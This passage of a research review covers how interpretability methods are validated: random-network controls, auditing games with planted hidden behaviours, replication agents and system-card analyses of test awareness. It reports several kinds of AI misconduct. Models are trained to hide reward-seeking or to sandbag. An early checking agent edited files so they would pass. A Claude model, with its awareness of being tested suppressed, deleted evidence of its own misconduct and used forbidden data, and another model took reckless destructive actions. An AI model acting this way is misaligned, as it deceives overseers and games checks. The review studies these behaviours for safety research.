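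*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied a different control, in which the language model is fully trained but part of the autoencoder stays at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
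| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In their review, Shi and colleagues identify tests that better distinguish ordinary autoencoders from those with random, fixed feature directions. The ordinary autoencoders led by as much as 7.9% when a detector could use five features, and the random ones were markedly worse at controlling the name-picking circuit. Such tests give better evidence that an autoencoder has learned something about the network.

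### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal version of this control. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to many randomised copies, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100 random networks, it can fall to about 0.01.

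The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 random copies of the network in each case. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was favourable beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

Another experiment examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, a probe could already predict a place's latitude and longitude fairly well from the numbers that represent its name before the first layer (an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Passing those numbers through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. The probe did slightly better with the trained layers than with the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. The model builds up some geographical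 information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because the test measures what training added, and some information is easy to read from the words themselves. Researchers can also choose other controls, such as shuffling the labels, randomising one layer or using a partly trained version of the network, and each tests something different. For a deception probe, for example, a random network would be too easy a control because it can't produce a deceptive answer. Running the probe on a model that gives honest answers about the same subjects would be more useful. If the probe flags just as many answers there, it is probably responding to the subject rather than to deception.

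The paper answers the objection that interpretability needs better methods more than statistics by noting that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. Others would judge an explanation by its usefulness, but a usefulness score also needs a control. The paper exempts exploratory work. It considers the comparison with random networks a weak test, because a method that passes may still leave several incompatible explanations.

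The test requires no retraining, and some controls need only one extra run of the model, so it can be routine. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list the lack of such controls among the field's common pitfalls and advise auditors to check that a method's results get worse when there is nothing to find.

### Models with a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In the best-known game, which Anthropic organised in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers used in its training, even by exploiting their flaws, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the behaviour. The fourth could only converse with the model, whereas the others also had its weights and training data. The successful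 teams used sparse autoencoders among other tools, but they could also search the training data, so the game doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, in which investigators had to work out which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The models' answers alone were not enough to identify them. Several internal methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming, so the paper does not consider this strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. The researchers also couldn't estimate a success rate, because there was only one team of investigators.

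An AI agent can repeat a game from scratch, which human investigators can't do once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare 13 sets of tools. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four models, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

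| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

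The three most successful tools all use a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and none needs access to the activations of the model being tested. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Whether interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They planted some behaviours by training on documents that describe the behaviour, and others by training on conversations that demonstrate it. In models trained less strongly against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for behaviours planted with documents, but made almost no difference for those planted with conversations. In models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of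 model.

Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 attempts when a helper had the model continue raw text.

The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent followed those false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect a more capable agent to use the tools better, so these results are stronger evidence about this agent's use of the tools than about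 what the tools can reveal.

AuditBench is also limited as a guide to safety decisions because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent is told to find one. An investigator examining a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure false alarms or how reassuring an unsuccessful search should be. Adding models with nothing planted would make it possible to measure both, though Sheshadri and colleagues note that ordinary models have their own quirks, which would make false alarms harder to count.

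These games also test less than a planted circuit does, because the organisers know what behaviour they trained into a model but not which heads or features produce it. A feature that leads an investigator to the right answer is a useful clue, but winning the game doesn't show that the model uses that feature.

### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be simpler or more distinct than one that arises naturally. Each network in InterpBench performs one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with the same components. Hidden behaviours in these tests usually come from a short final round of training on narrow data, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

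Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The most realistic method mixed the behaviour into the data for one of the original model's training stages instead of adding it afterwards. They also had 96 more models learn the behaviours by imitating a model that already had them.

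The team then tried four ways of reading or steering the activations. Success varied widely between models that behaved alike, and no simple ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, tools and models. However, behaviours from the more realistic training were often harder to find, and those learned by imitation were generally much harder. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the team left them out of the main results. These are small models with harmless quirks, so the size of the effect may differ in a frontier model. But a high score on behaviours planted in the usual way is a poor guide to how well a tool would work on others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures tools by how much they improve an investigator's predictions, and it likewise says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

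Gupta and colleagues reply that an easy test can still rule methods out, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network that performs one task won't describe a large language model faithfully. This is a good reason to run such tests, but the argument assumes that the planted network is easier in every way that matters to the method. The gradient-based method may have failed on InterpBench because the networks' gradients were tiny, which might not be true of a large model. AuditBench's agent sometimes failed even though its tools had found relevant evidence. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if researchers have excluded such explanations.

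A success is harder to generalise from. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on behaviours planted in many ways. A developer could do this by using several training methods to plant behaviours in copies of its own model, and including some copies with nothing planted. If a tool finds 90% of the behaviours planted by one method and 20% of those planted by another, the developer shouldn't assume that it would find more than 20% of behaviours that arise naturally, and even 20% could be too optimistic.

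## Replications and audits of published claims

A method that passes known-answer tests can still give a wrong result in a particular study because of a bug, an unlucky sample or poorly chosen settings. Suppose a team reports a circuit of 20 connections that a model uses to name capital cities. Other researchers can rerun the team's code on the same data to check whether the published procedure produces the published numbers. Even if it does, repeating the study with new prompts, random seeds or models might find only 12 of the 20 connections, and testing the claim with a method that rests on different assumptions might identify other connections.

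### Rerunning the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that judges interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. The paper tests the agent on 30 projects. People wrote ten of them, and AI agents produced the other 20, ten by replicating published studies and ten by investigating open questions, such as which circuit handles sarcasm.

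The agent applies a list of pass-or-fail checks on whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the code runs and reproduces the reported numbers, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on the fit between evidence and conclusions. These figures overstate the problems because many failures came from missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, and a project passed a check only if the agent marked it as a pass in all three runs.

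Some failures affected the conclusions. In one agent-written replication, the report claimed strong support for a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it scored the wrong answer slightly higher than the right one. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for its probing experiments and its attacks, and another included a file that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. These problems prevent others from checking the results with the files provided, but they don't show that the results were wrong.

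The agent's judgments matched those of human experts much more often when it could run the code. Versions that saw only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the experts about 45% of the time on average, compared with over 80% for the full version, which could run the code. The experts found 87 failures. The full version found 67 of those and 51 others. If the experts and the agent searched independently, and every failure they reported was real, there were probably about 15 more that neither found.

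The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them examined each project. Early versions of the agent also sometimes edited the files they were checking to make them pass, until the team restricted the agent's access. But the agent usually took less than an hour or so per project, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for the experts, so developers could run such checks routinely.

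According to Lan and colleagues, the group Second Look Research aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. Replications and criticisms are now often scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages, so someone assessing a claim may never find them.

### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

Rerunning the code with the same random seed does not show what another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

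The researchers paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction that detects it in the activations and another that the autoencoder uses to rebuild them. A pair counted as shared if both directions matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% with autoencoders four times as large, trained on Llama 3 8B.

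The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added training runs. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The feature paired with it in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A team that trains one autoencoder and finds no feature for deception therefore can't rule out that another random seed would have produced one.

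The overlap was higher for autoencoders with smaller dictionaries, longer training or some older designs. Earlier studies of such designs had reported overlaps above 90%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied features that fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% average is compatible with the lower figures because the team used smaller dictionaries on another model and compared only the directions that rebuild the activations.

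Removing the unstable features, which returned in at most 5% of runs, damaged the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they were active. Descriptions of the unstable features tended to mention word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. This is reassuring for researchers who want to explain how the model processes ordinary text, but less so for safety work, because a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would also have little effect on average.

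Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the activations. Suppose one run learns three features that point east, north and up, and another learns a feature that points midway between all three. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.58, so it counts as new, although it lies in the same three-dimensional space. The two runs have divided the same region differently. A claim that a model stores some kind of information in that region could then hold across seeds, even if a claim about one of the features would not.

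Researchers can get more stable features by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recur most often. After brief further training, an autoencoder built this way reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

### Circuits found in different samples

Circuits also vary, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much they change when the data or settings change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: picking names, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a date with a year later than the one given.

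When the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small was measured exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Most circuit searches replace this slow measurement with a fast gradient-based estimate, for which the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A connection's average effect therefore depends heavily on which prompts are sampled, and connections near the cut-off drop in and out of the circuit as the sample changes.

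To measure the effect on whole circuits, the team built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one and putting each back before the next draw. Each new dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. The team ran the full search on every dataset and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

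Two circuits of 20 connections with 12 in common have an index of 12/28, or 0.43. The team made the same comparison for circuits found in newly generated datasets and in reworded prompts:

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

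An index of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The team didn't reword the verb-agreement prompts, so the last row averages fewer tasks and the rows are not strictly comparable.

The choice of settings could matter even more. The team tried seven combinations of settings on the task with years, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Six produced circuits that were about equally good by one measure, disagreeing with the model on 19% or 20% of inputs. Yet two of those six had a Jaccard index below 0.10 with the circuit the team took as typical. The results for the other two tasks are weaker evidence, because every circuit found there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, and an inconsistent search matters little if none of its circuits reproduces the behaviour.

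More data or better estimates might reduce the variation, so Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that these models lack definite circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. The index counts every connection equally, so two circuits could score below 0.8 even if they shared nearly all the important connections, as Makou and colleagues' circuits did. A low index alone therefore isn't enough to reject a claim.

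In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace three kinds of variation to different causes. Their new search method substantially reduces the changes caused by resampling the data, so those changes come at least partly from the older method. They attribute the changes caused by rewording prompts to the models themselves, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. They consider large swings in a circuit's score between prompts mostly harmless, since extreme scores often result from how the score is defined.

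The second of these findings matters most for safety claims, because if rewording a request moves the computation to another circuit, evidence from one template covers only that template. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues measured for reworded prompts. The results may differ because the wording changed more in one study than in the other, so a report should include examples of the original and reworded prompts.

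### When different methods disagree

Repeating a method can't expose an assumption that all the repetitions share. The best-known example concerns small networks that learn to combine any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained these networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) using irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. On this account, the network in effect multiplies matrices, much as the modular addition network adds angles.

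Stander and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A group can be divided into equal-sized sets called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects fall into five cosets of 24, according to where the fifth object ends up. In their account, the network determines which coset contains the answer under several such divisions, until only one rearrangement remains.

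Both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues describe the two papers' conclusions as contradictory, and report that a third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, later found each to be partly right. The accounts can overlap because some functions fit both descriptions. For example, if a neuron outputs 0.8 when the fifth object ends up in second place and −0.2 otherwise, its output is the same for every member of a coset, but it is also a weighted sum of the entries in a single irreducible representation. Researchers looking for either pattern would find it. Stander and colleagues had noticed both patterns in their network, where groups of neurons concentrated on particular irreducible representations and responded to particular subgroups.

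Both teams had observed something real, so rerunning either team's code would not have settled the dispute. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' compact proofs were a stricter test. Stander and colleagues concluded from their own work that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for grading interpretability claims, defines triangulation as agreement between methods with different assumptions. *Verdicts* distinguishes this from running one method twice with different settings, which it counts as replication. The framework's strongest example is the pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern, such as "Harry Potter". Researchers have found these heads by examining where they attend, analysing their weights, ablating them and searching several models. An ablation might mislead by disturbing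 other components, but that would not distort an analysis of the weights. Barez and colleagues add that the later heads of such pairs appear abruptly during training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text.

Triangulation can also fail. When the framework's developers looked for one circuit by analysing weights and by gradient-based patching, the two methods selected almost entirely different components. *Design Principles* recommends publishing such a disagreement as a result in itself. Choosing the more convenient answer would hide three possibilities: one method may be flawed, both may be detecting different real properties, or the claim may be too vague to test.

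### Audits of how papers word their claims

A result can replicate and still not support the paper's claim about it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the conditions under which their evidence would single out the proposed mechanism. For activation patching, one condition is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. For sparse autoencoders, one is that the features match the units the model uses. Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, cast doubt on the second condition when they found that about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

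Lin and Liu chose ten papers for the first audit to represent four kinds of method, and one person coded them all. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not mention them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so with some caveats. The other two separated them, and both were about how such scores can mislead.

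Some of the audit's coding is open to dispute. It lists no falsifying test in the original study of the name-picking circuit, but in that study Wang and colleagues searched for cases where their circuit was incomplete and published the ones they found. Completeness is one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want such studies to test.

For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Lin and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

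kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| What the coders judged | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it includes a test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a score stands in for the assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether papers state their assumptions. They would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.26. When another person recoded the same records, kappa against the final labels fell to 0.08 on this question. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

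Their main finding is that none of the 30 papers had a section on its assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show whether the main text had such a section. The second audit therefore adds almost nothing to the first on this point. It is better evidence about abstracts, the only part of a paper that many readers see.

Joshi and colleagues relied on language models to code their larger audit, but they explain how claims based on particular methods become overstated. A sparse autoencoder is one way to describe activations with few features, but people read it as the model's own list of concepts. A written description of a feature may predict when the feature is active without showing that the model uses the concept in the description.

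A small, hand-picked sample can show that a problem exists and occurs with several methods, but not how common it is, because the researchers may have picked unusual papers without meaning to. Even if Lin and Liu had drawn their ten papers at random, finding no section on assumptions in any of them would be compatible with up to a quarter of all papers having one. Similarly, the ten human-written projects that Bai and colleagues examined provide useful examples of what goes wrong, but no reliable failure rate for the field. Refuting a general claim takes much less evidence than estimating a rate. Paulo and Belrose needed only two training runs to show that autoencoders trained on the same data do not always find the same features.

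Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and if so, how their method supports it. The main text would then list the assumptions and give a test of each, or at least say what finding would count against it. Authors would also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. This would help assessors even where the assumptions are doubtful, because they would know what to check.

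### Proposals for grading claims

Researchers have also proposed four ways to assess the evidence as a whole. Three cover the field generally. The fourth, from *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), concerns whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer.

| Proposal | What it assesses | Form of the result | How it combines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
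| Mechanistic Validity, May 2026 | Claims that a component carries out a computation | One of five tiers | The weakest kind of evidence limits the tier |
| Barez and colleagues, November 2026 | Methods and what they find | Scores on five dimensions, without levels | Researchers report all five |
| Lan and colleagues, 2026 | Published experiments | Guidelines for avoiding known pitfalls, without grades | Auditors use judgement |
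| Eftekharizadeh, September 2026 | Claims that a model uses a particular variable | Passes its control, or "not established" | Each result must beat its own control |

**Mechanistic Validity** comes closest to the maturity levels that engineers use. Its *Verdicts* page sets out these tiers, each of which includes the requirements of those before it:

| Tier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a measurement and a prediction that could fail |
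| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing random components does |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient and specific, and the result is consistent across prompts, seeds or ablation methods |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the claim holds on new kinds of prompt or another model size |
| Validated | The function of every part is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and tests have confirmed where the mechanism stops working |

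The framework divides evidence into five kinds, which concern whether the claim is well defined, the measurements are reliable, the component causes the behaviour, the result generalises, and the description fits the evidence. The weakest of the five sets the highest tier a claim can reach, so a claim with excellent interventions but unreliable measurements stays at "proposed". Oberkampf and colleagues warn against averaging for the same reason, although they would keep the separate scores instead of reducing them to one label. To limit what the label hides, assessors are also asked to state the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope.

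Two verdicts lie outside the tiers. A claim is "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it, and "underdetermined" if another explanation fits the evidence equally well. The developers' example of an underdetermined claim concerns a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. The circuit might track which variable name belongs to which argument or copy from a fixed distance back in the text. Testing the circuit on prompts where these explanations predict different answers would settle the question.

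The framework still needs editing. The pages that set out its tiers, kinds of evidence and principles have no named author and contradict one another. *Verdicts* ranks "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported", while *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below and doesn't require reliable measurements for it. Readers therefore can't judge how strong the evidence is from the word "triangulated" alone.

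The pages also contradict each other about the top tier. *The Five Validity Types* says no published paper has reached it, but *Verdicts* and *Verdict Tier 5* place two findings there. One is Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, included on the grounds that it explains every weight matrix in the network. But some of the network's neurons did not closely follow the proposed formula, and under the framework's own rules, a claim drops a tier if a part with an unknown function is found.

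**Barez and colleagues** provide formulas instead of tiers. Their five dimensions are:

- whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- how stable the finding is
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether the explanation helps people

Researchers measure an explanation's utility by asking people to predict a model's behaviour with and without it, then subtracting the success rate without it from the rate with it. If people are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, its utility is 0.1. None of the other three proposals includes such a test, although a developer who relies on an explanation needs it to improve people's predictions.

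One of their stability measures is

sensitivity to settings = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

where a low value is good. It depends on which result researchers put into it. The six circuits that Méloux and colleagues found to be equally accurate have a sensitivity of only about 0.05 if the result is their rate of disagreement with the model, even though some of them had almost no connections in common. An assessor would need to compare the circuits themselves as well. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only possible ones, that any pass mark still needs calibration, and that scoring all five dimensions may cost too much for large studies.

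Lan and colleagues match each common mistake with a remedy. If authors may have picked favourable examples, auditors should ask for results on random or complete sets of data, including failures. If a sparse autoencoder feature supposedly represents a concept, they should check how often the concept occurs without activating the feature. If patching results could depend on the corrupted prompt, they should ask for results from several kinds of corrupted prompt. Lan and colleagues expect researchers to refine these guidelines on a shared platform that would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption later proved false, the platform would notify everyone following the claim. The guidelines are still too general to produce a grade, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

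**Eftekharizadeh** requires researchers to compare every positive result with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the variable in question. The evidence is then the difference between them:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

The experiments put a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. Three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's hint.

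In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which answer the expert in the hint had named, with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of similar geometry, and many studies would have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels recording the expert's answer and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure and not from the hint.

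A fourth model passed on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh did not treat this as proof because the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh also did not treat a failed control as evidence that a model ignored the hint, since the model might use it in a way the experiment didn't test. This second rule would be useful beyond self-explanation, especially for claims that a model lacks some dangerous computation.

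The proposals also differ on when researchers must commit to a prediction. Bugaud proposes that they register one for every claim before generating the test data. Eftekharizadeh likewise fixed the methods and decision rules before looking at the test results. Mechanistic Validity requires an advance prediction only at its top tier, so a claim could be rated "triangulated" even if researchers chose the explanation after seeing all the evidence.

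A grade is of little use if it depends on who assigns it, so before a developer relies on a tier or a score, several people should grade the same claims independently and publish how often they agree. Lin and Liu's two coders disagreed about 13 of the 30 papers when judging whether the authors had stated their assumptions, which is a simpler task than any of these schemes would require.

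## Interpretability evidence in release decisions and outside reviews

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports its safety tests and its judgement of the risks. Anthropic's cards often include evidence from the model's internals. So far this evidence has mainly helped the company decide how far to trust its behavioural tests.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

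Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. During training, the model wrote more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. After writing this, models rarely do anything harmful, so good test results might not carry over to ordinary use. Evaluators could ignore the responses that mention a test, but the model might also recognise tests without mentioning them.

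The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one to find features that had become more active on "honeypots", artificial scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Activity increased the most for a feature for fake or suspicious content, and a feature for machine-generated text was also in the top ten. Features for fictional content and for discussions of AI safety ranked high on a similar test. The team measured activity only on the honeypot prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about a test. Features changed little on ordinary documents.

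None of these features represents exactly "this is a test", since a real phishing email is also suspicious and a real company may send machine-generated text. The team singled out four features because their meanings seemed relevant, but the same top-ten lists also included features for word fragments and for colons in data files.

To find out whether the model used this information, the team suppressed 14 directions in its activations by steering the model away from each one at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, including the original four. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the team subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario." from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario."

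| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without suppression | Misaligned actions without suppression | Misaligned actions under the most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing most of them led to misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer, and suppressing some led to none. In one scenario, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the team steered it away from the direction for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

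As a control, the team suppressed ten random autoencoder features with the same strength. Mentions of tests fell less and no misaligned actions followed, so strong disturbance alone does not explain the results. However, ten controls are few, since a single chosen direction would have a larger effect than all ten by luck one time in 11. Several directions did, which makes luck less likely, but the team had tried 14. The control also matched the strength of only the autoencoder features, because the directions from prompt pairs varied in size. Testing another hundred random directions would be an easy way to strengthen the result.

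Anthropic discusses two other explanations. The suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning, because the model deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when it misbehaves without suppression. The directions might also mix test awareness with ethical restraint. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

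The team repeated the experiment in longer conversations, using 50 scenarios run by another AI model. Suppressing some directions again increased misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. In one case the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

The team also checked whether the features matter when no one changes the activations. It collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often to leave enough other responses. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, and even less well when the team measured them on the prompt alone. They would therefore make a poor monitor, even though suppressing them can change what the model does.

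Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. But even with that recognition suppressed, the model did about as well as the company's earlier models or better. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, misbehaved about 11% of the time on the honeypots. The comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because nobody had suppressed test awareness in the older model. But it may still overstate how well Sonnet 4.5 behaves without test awareness, because removing one direction at a time may leave much of that awareness in place.

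Results from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 raise the same doubt. Suppression increased misbehaviour more in that version than in the final model, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the final model had also improved in ways unrelated to tests. The final model may instead have represented tests in more places, so that suppressing a single direction had less effect.

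Mowshowitz, writing from outside the company in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar conclusion from the model's behaviour. The model also improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use, so test awareness was probably not the main reason for its better scores. Mowshowitz still suspected that awareness had affected some results for which the card did not raise the issue.

In this release, interpretability was supporting evidence. It helped Anthropic interpret its behavioural tests and led the company to conclude that it needed more realistic ones. The team found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had grown, but described its experiments as "far from airtight" on this point. Anthropic also wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in real use.

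### Later system cards

In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes again suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and monitoring features to investigate cases where the model had deceived by omission. The card also has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". A deception monitor built on such a representation could mistakenly flag fiction.

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, and the company described this as a trend to watch. In the card for the more capable Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used internal evidence to interpret misbehaviour already observed. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analyses indicated that it represented them as transgressive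 while taking them. This finding affects the remedy, because clearer instructions about what counts as destructive might help a model that misjudges its actions but would do little for one that already recognises them as wrong.

Internal evidence has had less visible influence on the overall risk rating. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged the model largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Two months later, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to anything researchers had found in the activations.

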